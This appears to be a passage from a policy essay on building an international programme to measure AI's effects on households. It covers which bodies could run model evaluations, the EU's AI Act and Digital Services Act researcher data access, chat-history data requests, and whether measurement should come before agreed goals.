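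**The network of AI institutes** is the best candidate to run the model evaluations because it has run joint tests. It has little experience of household surveys, and most of its members rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. The EU is an exception, because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and appoint outside experts to evaluate the models. These powers exist to check compliance and investigate serious risks, so the Commission could not use them just to compile statistics.

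**Manchester Compact.** In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to secure the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government is putting the compact ahead of a dedicated domestic law. G20 agreements are normally not legally binding, so countries would probably promise to measure without being legally required to.

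Dividing the work among several bodies seems more realistic than giving it all to a single host. The Statistical Commission could approve the indicators, UNICEF could support the fieldwork where it already runs surveys, and the AI institutes could test the models. One small secretariat would still have to maintain the shared list of categories, or the three parts of the work would gradually stop using the same ones.

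### What researchers can learn without the companies

A household survey needs permission only from the respondents and, in most countries, the government. It can record who uses AI, who has stopped, what people pay for it, and whether they have lost money to fraud. Testers can also question any public chatbot through an ordinary account, although its terms of use may limit automated testing. They can download open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained model, and test them on their own computers.

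Users can supply some of the records. Under EU data protection law, people have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Interviewers could ask adults to download their chat history and share part of it, which would show how often they really used the chatbot and what it told them. People with embarrassing conversations would be less likely to agree, and the histories would contain details about friends and relatives who had not consented.

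Other parts of the work require the companies' cooperation. Only they know exactly which version each user received, how often their safeguards activated, and what their internal tests found. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the company or a regulator gives them access.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some company data. It covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. A researcher applies to a national regulator and has to meet several conditions:

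- The researcher belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests.
- The application discloses who is funding the research.
- The project studies "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to children or to public health, or what platforms do to reduce them.
- The researcher can keep the data secure and confidential.

If the regulator approves the request, the platform has to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed procedure has applied since October 2025. Researchers who meet fewer conditions can get data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts.

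This law would help measure how sexual deepfakes spread on a social network, or what health information people get from AI summaries in a large search engine. It is much less useful for studying private conversations with a chatbot, because the law was written for services that publish users' content or search the web. It covers a standalone chatbot only if the Commission decides it fits one of those categories.

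The law also covers only research on risks within the EU, so a team studying chatbots in Kenya could not use it to obtain Kenyan records. Unless other countries pass similar laws, researchers will get the best company data where regulators are strongest and will depend more on the household survey elsewhere.

### Measuring AI without agreed goals

A sceptic could object that this plan puts measurement before goals. MICS measured progress towards goals that governments had already signed at the World Summit for Children. Khan and Hancioglu write that the summit "essentially created the institutional duty" to develop the surveys. Governments have no such agreed goals for AI, and they would disagree about many of the possible ones. One health ministry may see a chatbot that comforts lonely teenagers as cheap support, while another may see it as a danger.

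But measurement can begin with harms that are already illegal or widely condemned. Nearly every country has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which obliges governments to protect children from sexual exploitation. The Sustainable Development Goals include a target to end the abuse and exploitation of children. The UN convention against cybercrime, adopted in December 2024, requires countries that join to outlaw online fraud and child sexual abuse material. Fraud and hiring discrimination are crimes or civil wrongs in most places, whether or not anyone used AI. Disrupting Harm has already surveyed children in 25 countries on this basis, without a numerical target for sexual deepfakes.

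However, a list of crimes would be too narrow for the whole programme. It would leave out lost jobs and emotional dependence, which are mostly legal, as well as every benefit. A survey limited to crimes could make AI look harmful everywhere, even in a country where it had helped far more people than it hurt. The core therefore needs a few outcomes that AI could either improve or worsen, such as scores in supervised exams or whether people got medical advice when they needed it.

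The objection is stronger when it concerns funding. A government can agree that fraud is wrong without wanting to pay for an international comparison of it, and MICS nearly lapsed after its first goals expired. If an AI programme had no goals, fewer ministries would ask for its results, so its funding would be easier to cut.

Starting without targets also has an advantage, because a ministry that has promised to reach a certain figure has a reason to want the survey to show it. Reaching agreement could also take years, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that clear evidence about AI may arrive too late for governments to act on it.

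Governments could set targets after a first survey has given them a baseline, whereas at the World Summit for Children they set the targets first. The UN General Assembly has asked the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, to seek common ground among governments on priorities for governing AI. Governments could use those talks to choose a few indicators and pay for the survey.
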